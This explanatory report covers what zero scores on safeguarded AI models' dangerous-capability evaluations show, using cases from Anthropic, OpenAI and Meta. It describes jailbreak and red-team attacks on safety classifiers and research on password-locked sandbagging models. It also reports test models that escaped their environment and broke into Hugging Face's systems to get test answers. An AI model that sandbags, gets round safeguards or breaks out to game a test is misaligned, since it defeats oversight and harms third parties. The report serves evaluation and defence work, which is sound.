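# What a zero score on a safeguarded model's dangerous capability evaluation shows

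## What the evaluation measures and how a safeguard changes the score

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testers run their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes them as a common trigger for developers' safety plans, so a score that is too low can lead a company to release a dangerous model with too little protection.

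Companies add safeguards to most models the public uses. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training that teaches it to refuse, filters that block requests, limits on access, or monitoring of accounts. The safeguarded system is the model together with the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Testers can evaluate the model with or without its safeguards, and a safeguarded system can score zero on a test that the model would mostly pass without them.

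### A harmless example

Suppose a tester sets up a practice server with one weakness, such as an unchanged default password, and hides a file on it that contains a random string. The model gets a command line and an instruction to find the string. A program compares the model's answer with the right one and records a pass or a fail. Security specialists call such exercises capture-the-flag and use them for training and competitions. The exercise harms nobody, but it requires some of the same skills an intruder needs.

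Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models on 40 challenges of this kind. Each model had ten fifteen-minute attempts at each challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt worked. The models solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the challenges. On a separate set of ten practice machines, all four models scored zero, although with hints they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average. A model that completes half the steps gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that completes none.

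Even a high score does not show that a model would lead to harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, focuses on uplift, which is what a model adds to the tools a particular actor already has. In one study that the guide cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The first study showed real uplift on a written task, but a tester who relied on it alone would have overestimated the danger.

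### What safeguards do to a request

A user who gives the practice-server task to a commercial AI product may fail to complete it for several reasons. The developer may have trained the model to decline such requests, which is called refusal training. The developer may also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the request and the model's output and block the exchange when either looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both measures for Claude Fable 5, which the AI company released in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a cybersecurity request, the user got a notice and the request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is called fallback.

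Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The classifiers could easily block a harmless request to break into a practice server, along with much of a cyber evaluation. Anthropic sold the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. The two versions could therefore get quite different scores even though they share a model.

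A classifier's settings can greatly change an evaluation's result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with a block on almost all biology queries, then retrained the classifier in August and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. An evaluator who asked the product everyday biology questions before and after the change could have recorded very different scores, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic's own capability assessments, meanwhile, showed that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to somebody developing a biological weapon.

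Some safeguards target the ability itself. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for measures that limit what a model knows, such as leaving weapons-related documents out of its training data or trying to make it unlearn them afterwards. If such a measure works, the model is less capable, although researchers have restored some abilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. Refusal training, classifiers and access rules instead leave the ability intact but make it harder to use.

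### Why a run can end in zero

If the model fails the practice-server task in all 100 attempts, the simplest explanation is that it cannot do the task, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it loses track of the task partway through.

The model may instead have refused, and a refusal can be hard to recognise. In Meta's tests, OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b had the best overall score on the 40 challenges but solved none of the hardest ones. The testers noticed that in some replies it described a general strategy but never carried it out. They called these replies "soft refusals" and thought they might have contributed to the zero. A classifier can also cause a zero, even when the model doesn't refuse, by blocking the request before it reaches the model or a correct answer before it reaches the tester.

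The fault may also lie in the test harness, the software that gives the model tasks and grades its answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of badly formatted answers and of bugs or wrong settings that degrade the model's performance. In Meta's biology and chemistry tests, two models sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so the testers added a step to extract the answers before grading.

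Lastly, the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions on its release from one that holds back effort on assigned safety work; only the first is relevant to these scores. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. A second team, which did not know which models these were, classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved models that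 weren't sandbagging too, so a jump in the score was weak evidence of sandbagging. The sandbagging models had been built to deceive, and Taylor and colleagues think current models would probably not escape basic monitoring. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have an ability despite a low score and an ordinary-looking transcript.

Testers distinguish these causes by reading transcripts and repeating the test under other conditions. They cannot do so from the score alone, as simple arithmetic shows.

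### The arithmetic of a blocked test

Let c be the share of runs in which the model succeeds when its safeguards are off. Testers measure c in a safeguards-off run, an evaluation of the same model with the safeguards removed or reduced. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group (*Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

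Let b be the share of runs that the safeguards block, whether by refusal or by classifier. In a benign run, where the tester puts the tasks plainly and makes no attempt to get round the safeguards, the score is about

c × (1 − b)

The score is zero when c = 0.8 and b = 1, and also when c = 0, whatever the value of b. When b = 1, the score no longer depends on c, so even a thousand more benign runs would not let us estimate c from it.

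Dombrowski and colleagues use the same multiplication to measure what they call effective dangerous capabilities. They multiply a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge by the rate at which the model complies with a separate set of harmful requests. Across two families of downloadable models, the gap between the product with safeguards and the product without them widened as the models grew. This is expected from the formula because the gap is c × b, so if a stronger model refuses about as often as a weaker one, its safeguards hold back more capability.

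The formula is only approximate because multiplying assumes that the safeguards block easy and hard tasks at the same rate. Suppose the model can do five of ten tasks and a classifier blocks five of the ten. The formula gives 25%. But if the classifier blocks exactly the five that the model can do, the score is zero even though b is only one half, and if it blocks the other five, the score is 50%. Fallback also changes the score. If every request goes to a weaker model that solves 30% of the tasks, the safeguarded system scores 30%, or zero if the tester counts each handover as a failure.

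People who want harmful help will not always ask plainly. For an attacker A, let p_A be the chance that A gets past the safeguards within the time and money available, and c_A the success rate once past them. The score is then about

c_A × p_A

Suppose p_A is 0.1. The attacker now succeeds up to 8% of the time against the system where c was 0.8, but still 0% of the time where c was zero, because that system lacks the dangerous capability even without the safeguard. Both systems had the same benign score. Residual risk is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place, and it depends on the attacker's success rate, the number of attackers, and the damage each could do.

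It is "up to" 8% because a jailbreak can make the model's output worse. A jailbreak is any input or procedure that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it may leave the model confused or distracted. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that one jailbreak cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by as much as 91% while another did not reduce it at all, and that more capable models did not lose less accuracy. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models do lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and measured an average loss of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. In the example, those losses would reduce 8% to about 5.4% and 7.4%.

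Those figures come from multiple-choice science questions. In a preliminary experiment on a task that, like the practice server, required a series of actions, the average loss was 40% even for a version of Opus 4.6. But an attacker can choose the jailbreak, and the strongest one in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the science questions by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on degraded output when arguing that a model is safe, which in practice means setting c_A equal to c.

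### Who is attacking, and how hard

The value of p_A is meaningless unless the attacker A is specified. An attacker model states what is assumed about the attacker's skill, knowledge, access, time and money. Access alone makes a large difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, attackers who see the probabilities behind its answers, and attackers who see only the finished text. The paper also assumes the attacker has ample computing power, to test whether a defence can fail at all. A company worried about lone amateurs might assume a much weaker attacker and get a much smaller p_A without contradicting the paper.

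Meta's testers also assumed a particular attacker, a malicious user with no expertise in developing language models, so they did not retrain the models to bring out harmful abilities. Anyone can download Code World Model, including people with that expertise, and the published scores do not cover them. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a stricter requirement in the European code, that testing methods match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

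Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. The simplest version is a static attack, which is prepared in advance and stays the same however the safeguard responds. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies each response and revises the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. A zero under static attack is therefore evidence only about attackers who reuse known attacks and stop when those fail.

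Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. This rate differs from p_A, although the two are easy to confuse. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguard has a weakness, provided somebody checks that the output is genuine. That does not settle how serious the weakness is. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which work across most or all tasks of a harmful kind. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because they prove only that those particular attempts did not work. With enough similar trials, a statistician can put an upper limit on the success rate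 of attempts of that sort, but the limit does not apply to kinds of attempt that nobody made.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the general form of the argument. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because security is a claim about a future with no end date. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record cannot show that the password is safe or refute the claim that a thief will guess it one day.

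The same asymmetry applies to c. One success in a safeguards-off run proves that the model has the ability, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers had poor tools or wrote poor prompts.

Herley does allow that a security claim can be tested if it replaces "secure" with a list of stated goals. For example, people can observe whether a system withstood a particular team, with particular access, for forty hours. The goals can still prove insufficient, which people discover when an attacker does something that was not on the list.

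## Low scores that came from refusals and not from lack of ability

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, independent testers ran it through their usual benchmarks, and some of the results were poor measures of its ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the model ranked second or 94th, depending on how the tester counted refusals. GPQA is an ordinary academic test, and nobody seriously doubted that Fable 5 could answer most of the questions.

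### One run, several scores

The benchmarking company Vals AI reports on its results page, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the model refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so the company had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer those requests instead. The GPQA score with those answers included was 93.18%. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and Fable 5 got 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch.

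The formula c × (1 − b) roughly estimates how much the classifiers blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 94.1% on GPQA for Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards. If c is 0.941 and the score is 0.5556, then b is about 0.41, or roughly four questions in ten. Opus 4.8 must have answered about nine in ten of the blocked questions correctly to raise the total to 93.18%, so those questions can't have been especially hard.

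ProgramBench tests whether a model can write code that behaves the same way as a compiled program, given the program and its documentation. Fable 5 was blocked on every task, with a fallback rate of 100% in The Batch's chart. Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5 because its cyber classifiers block this kind of task. Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden tests and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%. Fable 5 would therefore have scored zero if refusals counted as failures, and with fallback on it would have scored the same as Opus 4.8.

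Evaluators had to decide whether to score the model or the product. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the product, with fallback switched on so that blocked questions went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came first on its index with 64.9, although Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks. That score is useful to somebody deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, which use the same fallback. A developer who connects to the model directly without turning on fallback gets only a refusal, so a score that counts refusals as failures is more realistic for them.

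A score that blends two models' results can also hide frequent refusals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. The difference is small even though 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal. Those trials continued with Opus 4.8, which scores 82.7% by itself.

Some evaluators tried to measure the model on its own by leaving out blocked tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, found that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This method gets closer to the model's ability, but it can inflate the score of a model that refuses often. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding agents, compared the two models on 917 tasks and found that Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. It had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting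 those as zeros would have lowered Fable 5's average to about 90 and probably put Opus 4.8 ahead.

How blocked tasks are counted matters most when many tasks are blocked. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the model's September successor and reports the score both ways. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks needed help from a fallback model. The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% when assisted tasks counted as failures, or 60 and 28 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. Of these three figures, 42% is the best guide to what the model can do, but only if the blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest. They may have been harder, since the fallback runs solved just 16% of them.

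Outside testers could not use Mythos 5 to check whether low scores came from refusals or lack of ability, because only trusted partners had access to it. Fable 5's scores also changed when Anthropic changed the classifiers. Mercor, which runs the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, found that Fable 5's score fell by about ten points after Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier in July.

### Which layer refused

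Classifiers outside the model did most of the blocking for Fable 5. In OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 models, the model's own training was enough to produce a score near zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the GPT-5.6 models to refuse harmful requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the family, it also runs classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, scans certain conversations to block unsafe output, and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. All of these except the training are system-level safeguards, which OpenAI can switch off without changing the model.

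OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model responded to a set of advanced cybersecurity requests that OpenAI wrote, on subjects such as developing exploits and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved security workers that removes the system-level guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further for vetted researchers, completed 95.0%.

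Removing the system-level guardrails raised the 1.5% rate by only half a percentage point, so they were not the main reason it was low. Sol's trained refusals were enough to keep the rate near zero on these requests without them.

The outer guardrails might still have blocked nearly all of the same requests, but we can't tell from a comparison in which the model refuses anyway. To measure the guardrails separately, OpenAI would have to put a model that complies with such requests, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, behind them and count how many requests still got through. Its announcement doesn't include that figure.

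The jump from 2.0% to 95.0% is harder to interpret because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown vulnerabilities and building exploits from them. The completion rates don't show how much of the difference came from each change. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to test a copy of Sol with its refusals removed and its skills unchanged.

Other tests make lack of skill an unlikely explanation for Sol's 2.0%. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, gives Sol an average success rate of 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on vulnerability research and exploitation. The ExploitBench result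 also shows that Sol, with the same access, refuses almost all of one set of cyber requests and works hard on another, so a refusal rate applies only to the requests it was measured on.

The 95.0% figure measures how often the model responds, and a response can contain an exploit that does not work. The figure is therefore evidence about how often the safeguards stop a request, but it is very little evidence about how well the model does the task.

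### How to diagnose a zero

A tester who gets a zero can usually start with the logs, which take little effort to read. When Anthropic's classifiers block a developer's request, the reply includes a reason and a category, so a short script can count the blocks. Fallback to another model is easier to miss. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers who read only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

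LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. A grader who sees four sensible steps and then no answer could easily conclude that the model was unable to finish the task.

Reading the logs sometimes rules out refusals as the cause of a model's failures. Endor Labs, a software security company, read Fable 5's conversations on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities and found no safety refusals, although other users had reported them. Fable 5's failures in that experiment therefore had other causes.

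Logs are less useful when the model gives a vague answer without openly refusing, or when the test software loses the answer. A positive control helps in these cases. In laboratory science, this is a sample that should give a positive result, so a negative one reveals a fault in the test. In a capability evaluation, it is a task that a less capable model has already completed. ProgramBench has many such tasks, because Opus 4.8 does well on it. If a system built on a stronger model fails tasks that Opus 4.8 completed, the tester should suspect a block or a broken test before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

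The tester must turn fallback off when running controls, or the weaker model will complete them and hide the block. The controls must also resemble the dangerous tasks closely enough to trigger the same safeguard. If the system answers an arithmetic question but fails every cyber task, the tester has learned only that the test software works. An easy cyber task that Opus 4.8 can do is a more informative control, though the result still doesn't show whether the stronger model could do the hard tasks.

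Only a run with safeguards off can show whether a model that refused has the ability being tested, and the tester has to say which safeguards were off. Even without its system-level guardrails, Sol refused nearly everything in OpenAI's set. For many of its biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, from which it had removed the harmlessness safeguards. It had not directly compared this version with the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A tester should therefore read the logs of the safeguards-off run too.

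*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a small example of the same problem. The study put 630 questions about crimes to 16 models, both plainly and with various jailbreaks, and another AI model graded the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Gemma-2B, the smallest model tested, kept scoring low on jailbreaks that worked on much larger models. It might have been well trained to refuse, or too limited to say anything harmful.

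Tseng and colleagues found that the model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the time, depending on the jailbreak. When it did answer, it gave structured, multi-step replies about as specific as those of larger models. They concluded that the low scores came mainly from refusals. The specific replies support this conclusion better than the refusal rate does, because the study counted every reply with a grade of 1 as a refusal, and a clumsy answer that helped nobody could also get a 1. A specific reply can still be wrong, so these replies are weaker evidence of ability than correct answers on a test with known solutions.

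### Publishing both scores, and what to make of them

Scores with and without safeguards can each mislead on their own, so an obvious remedy is to publish both, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI. The score without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by jailbreaking the model, retraining it, or stealing a copy. The score with safeguards shows whether they work, provided the testers also attack them. If a company publishes only the score with safeguards, the model may be weak, with few dangerous capabilities for the safeguards to block. The score would then show little about how well the same safeguards would work on a stronger model.

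Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to set off any filters. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the knowledge questions right. Compliance alone would have made o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe, although anyone who stole o1 would have got a more knowledgeable model.

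At the time, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards and with reduced refusals, while Anthropic reported only on models with reduced refusals and Google only on models with safeguards. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic still reports only one version for most tests, but it states which one and gives scores for both on a few benchmarks.

A company that reports two scores still has to explain why they should reassure anyone, and companies have often failed to do so. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies rarely stated what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI concluded, without explaining why, that the model fell short of its threshold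 for high risk. Stein-Perlman also complains that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta turned out to be right that the model was not dangerous, but its tests had given it no good reason to think so.

This criticism concerns models from 2025. OpenAI now treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. To justify releasing these models, the companies need evidence that the safeguards hold, rather than a low score with safeguards off. Stein-Perlman's question about what result would change the company's mind applies equally to that evidence.

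A safeguards-off score can mislead in the opposite direction, because the public cannot use the system it describes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports tests on a simulated company network. The designers had deliberately included no way to break in, but both models solved it. The institute had disabled the cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. Treating the result as the risk from an ordinary subscription assumes that every attacker always gets past the safeguards.

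Running a highly capable model without safeguards is also dangerous. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals and no production classifiers escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI now runs that test in isolated environments with tighter security and monitors the models for misaligned behaviour.

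## Claude Fable 5's cyber tests, run as benchmarks and then under attack

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic measured the underlying model's hacking ability with safeguards off, recorded how the classifiers handled plain requests, and had several groups attack the classifiers. The tests all used one model or a close stand-in for it, so they show how much a single system's score can change with the test conditions. Anthropic did not report how Fable 5 scores on cyber tests with fallback switched on, and instead inferred how it would score.

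### The model with its safeguards off

Anthropic ran its cyber benchmarks on Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards. Its largest lead over Opus 4.8 was in a test on the Firefox browser. Testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an older Claude model had found in Firefox 147, and asked it to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it to another directory. With five trials per group, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, a useful step, but rarely turned that into a complete exploit.

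The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where the model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of 1,507 flaws on the first try and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. Anthropic also built a test from Google's OSS-Fuzz project in which the model gets no clues about the flaw. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80.0% of about 830 targets and fully hijacked the program's execution in 13, while Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash in 61.5%. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a browser exploit, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

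Each of these tests covers only part of an attack. The Firefox trials left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an exploit that worked there would not by itself compromise a Firefox user. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on whole simulated networks. The model completed the attack on one weakly defended company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but did not complete attacks on a similar network with basic security measures or on an industrial control system. None of the networks had defenders who responded to the attack.

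Even so, Mythos 5 is clearly better than Opus 4.8 at turning a flaw into an exploit. Fable 5's safeguards have to keep users from getting that extra capability.

### Plain requests, with fallback off and on

Fable 5's cyber safeguard works in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on both results.

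Anthropic wrote in its launch post that these safeguards prevent Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber tasks. The accompanying chart covered Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench. According to its caption, Fable 5 ran in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The lack of progress therefore reflects the classifiers' blocking rather than the model's skill.

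Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes. Mythos 5 also had 410 runs (41 flaws, five trials each, with and without prompts to keep going), so Anthropic probably ran the safeguards over those. The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. The model had usually done some work by then, and ExploitBench gives points for early steps such as reproducing a crash, so a blocked run could score above zero. Anthropic gives no ExploitBench score for Fable 5 and leaves the benchmark out of the launch chart.

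The three unflagged episodes are 0.7% of the total, a rate that could matter to someone who made many attempts. But those three may have gone unflagged because the model gave up early or did nothing dangerous, and someone who keeps triggering flags also gives Anthropic reason to look at the account.

Fallback changes the scores much more than the missed episodes do. The last column below uses Opus 4.8's own scores, as Anthropic's reasoning implies.

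| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, fallback off | Fable 5, fallback on (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 88.4% | No progress | 8.8% |
| CyberGym flaws reproduced | 83.8% | No progress | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets with any crash | 80.0% | No progress | 61.5% |

On CyberGym, Fable 5 makes no progress with fallback off, but with fallback to Opus 4.8 on, it scores within six points of the unsafeguarded model. The higher score does not mean that the safeguards failed, since Opus 4.8 can do most of CyberGym by itself and is available to anyone. The zero with fallback off exaggerates the protection, because a person whom Fable 5 refuses can ask Opus 4.8 directly. Firefox is a better test of the safeguards because Opus 4.8 is far behind the unsafeguarded model there.

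### Whether Fable 5 adds anything to Opus 4.8

Anthropic reasons that because the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber evaluations, Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives no uplift over it. The company therefore left Fable 5's cyber evaluation results out of the system card.

The missed episodes barely weaken this argument. If the 407 flagged ExploitBench episodes would have averaged 5.56 points, as Opus 4.8 did, and the three unflagged ones all earned the maximum of 16, the overall average would rise by less than 0.1 points.

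The handover between models is a bigger uncertainty. Fable 5 works on the problem for 27 turns on average before Opus 4.8 takes over, and Opus 4.8 may benefit from whatever Fable 5 has worked out. How much this helps depends on which part of the task is hard. In the Firefox trials, Opus 4.8 mostly failed at the end, when it had to turn partial control into a full exploit, so good early work from a stronger model would probably not make it succeed. On OSS-Fuzz, the model first has to find a flaw, and Mythos 5 finds more of them than Opus 4.8, so a few good turns at the start could matter more there.

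The inferred score could also be too high. Anthropic measured Opus 4.8's ExploitBench score with all safeguards off, but Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards on by default, and Anthropic recommends that people who need it for this kind of work apply through a verification programme. An ordinary user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 may get less help than the benchmark score suggests.

The inference is therefore reasonable for people who ask plainly, though one run with fallback on would have measured this directly. It does not cover people who try to get past the classifiers. When Anthropic redeployed the model after a suspension in June, it still wrote that Fable 5 provides no "unique offensive capabilities", citing the strength of the safeguards. Whether that claim holds against a determined attacker depends on p_A, the chance of getting past the safeguards, which benign runs cannot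 measure.

### Attacks on the classifiers

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so the tasks also served as positive controls.

Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself, and others attacked a copy of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards ("guarded Opus 4.8" in the table). In the public bug bounty, for example, the copy used the same classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for it because a probe reads the internal activity of one specific model.

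| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed partner with 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 | Single requests | 0% compliance |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bug bounty | Guarded Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
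| Trajectory Labs | Guarded Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then parts of longer tasks |

The unnamed partner asked for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 refused every request, with or without a public jailbreak. Public jailbreaks are static, so a developer can collect them and train against them before launch. The UK institute's red-teamers developed a new jailbreak in a few hours, and it got Fable 5 to answer single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both groups tested the final launch version of the safeguards, so the difference most likely comes from the attackers. The partner's zero score would have been a poor predictor of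 what a skilled team could do in a few hours.

Anthropic's automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training. When the safeguards block it, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. With their default safeguards on, the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but it got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. If the model behind Fable 5 could complete at least 73% of the tasks, as Opus 4.7 did, then p_A for this attacker is at most about 0.07.

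Multiplying 0.07 by the Firefox score gives 6%, but that is not a sound estimate of how often this attacker would get a working Firefox exploit, because the tasks were short and mostly simple. Anthropic says some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. A longer task gives the safeguards more chances to detect misuse. Anthropic argues that the remaining 5% is not a significant weakness because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. That is a fair point about uplift, since weaker models complete most of these tasks anyway.

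The 5% may also make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers, and it developed the attacker used in this test as part of the same work. The classifiers may have learned from attacks much like the ones in the test, so an outsider who attacks differently could succeed more often.

The bug bounty, which Anthropic runs with the security company Gray Swan, brought in many outsiders. They made 100,000 attempts in about 1,000 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds. Most attempts must have been quick, so the hours measure effort better than the count does. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and both needed task-specific work.

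Anthropic lists several limits on this evidence. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, as a real attacker might. Identity checks and a short schedule also reduced the number of attempts in the private competition, the only one in which people attacked Fable 5 itself. The launch post cites the 1,000 hours, but only the system card says that the target was a guarded Opus 4.8.

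Trajectory Labs got furthest among the contractors. It had developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, and after spending five days adapting it to the launch version, it used the guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they did not work on other tasks. When it searched for a universal jailbreak, it got answers to some single requests and made limited progress on longer work. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked some borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of its tasks.

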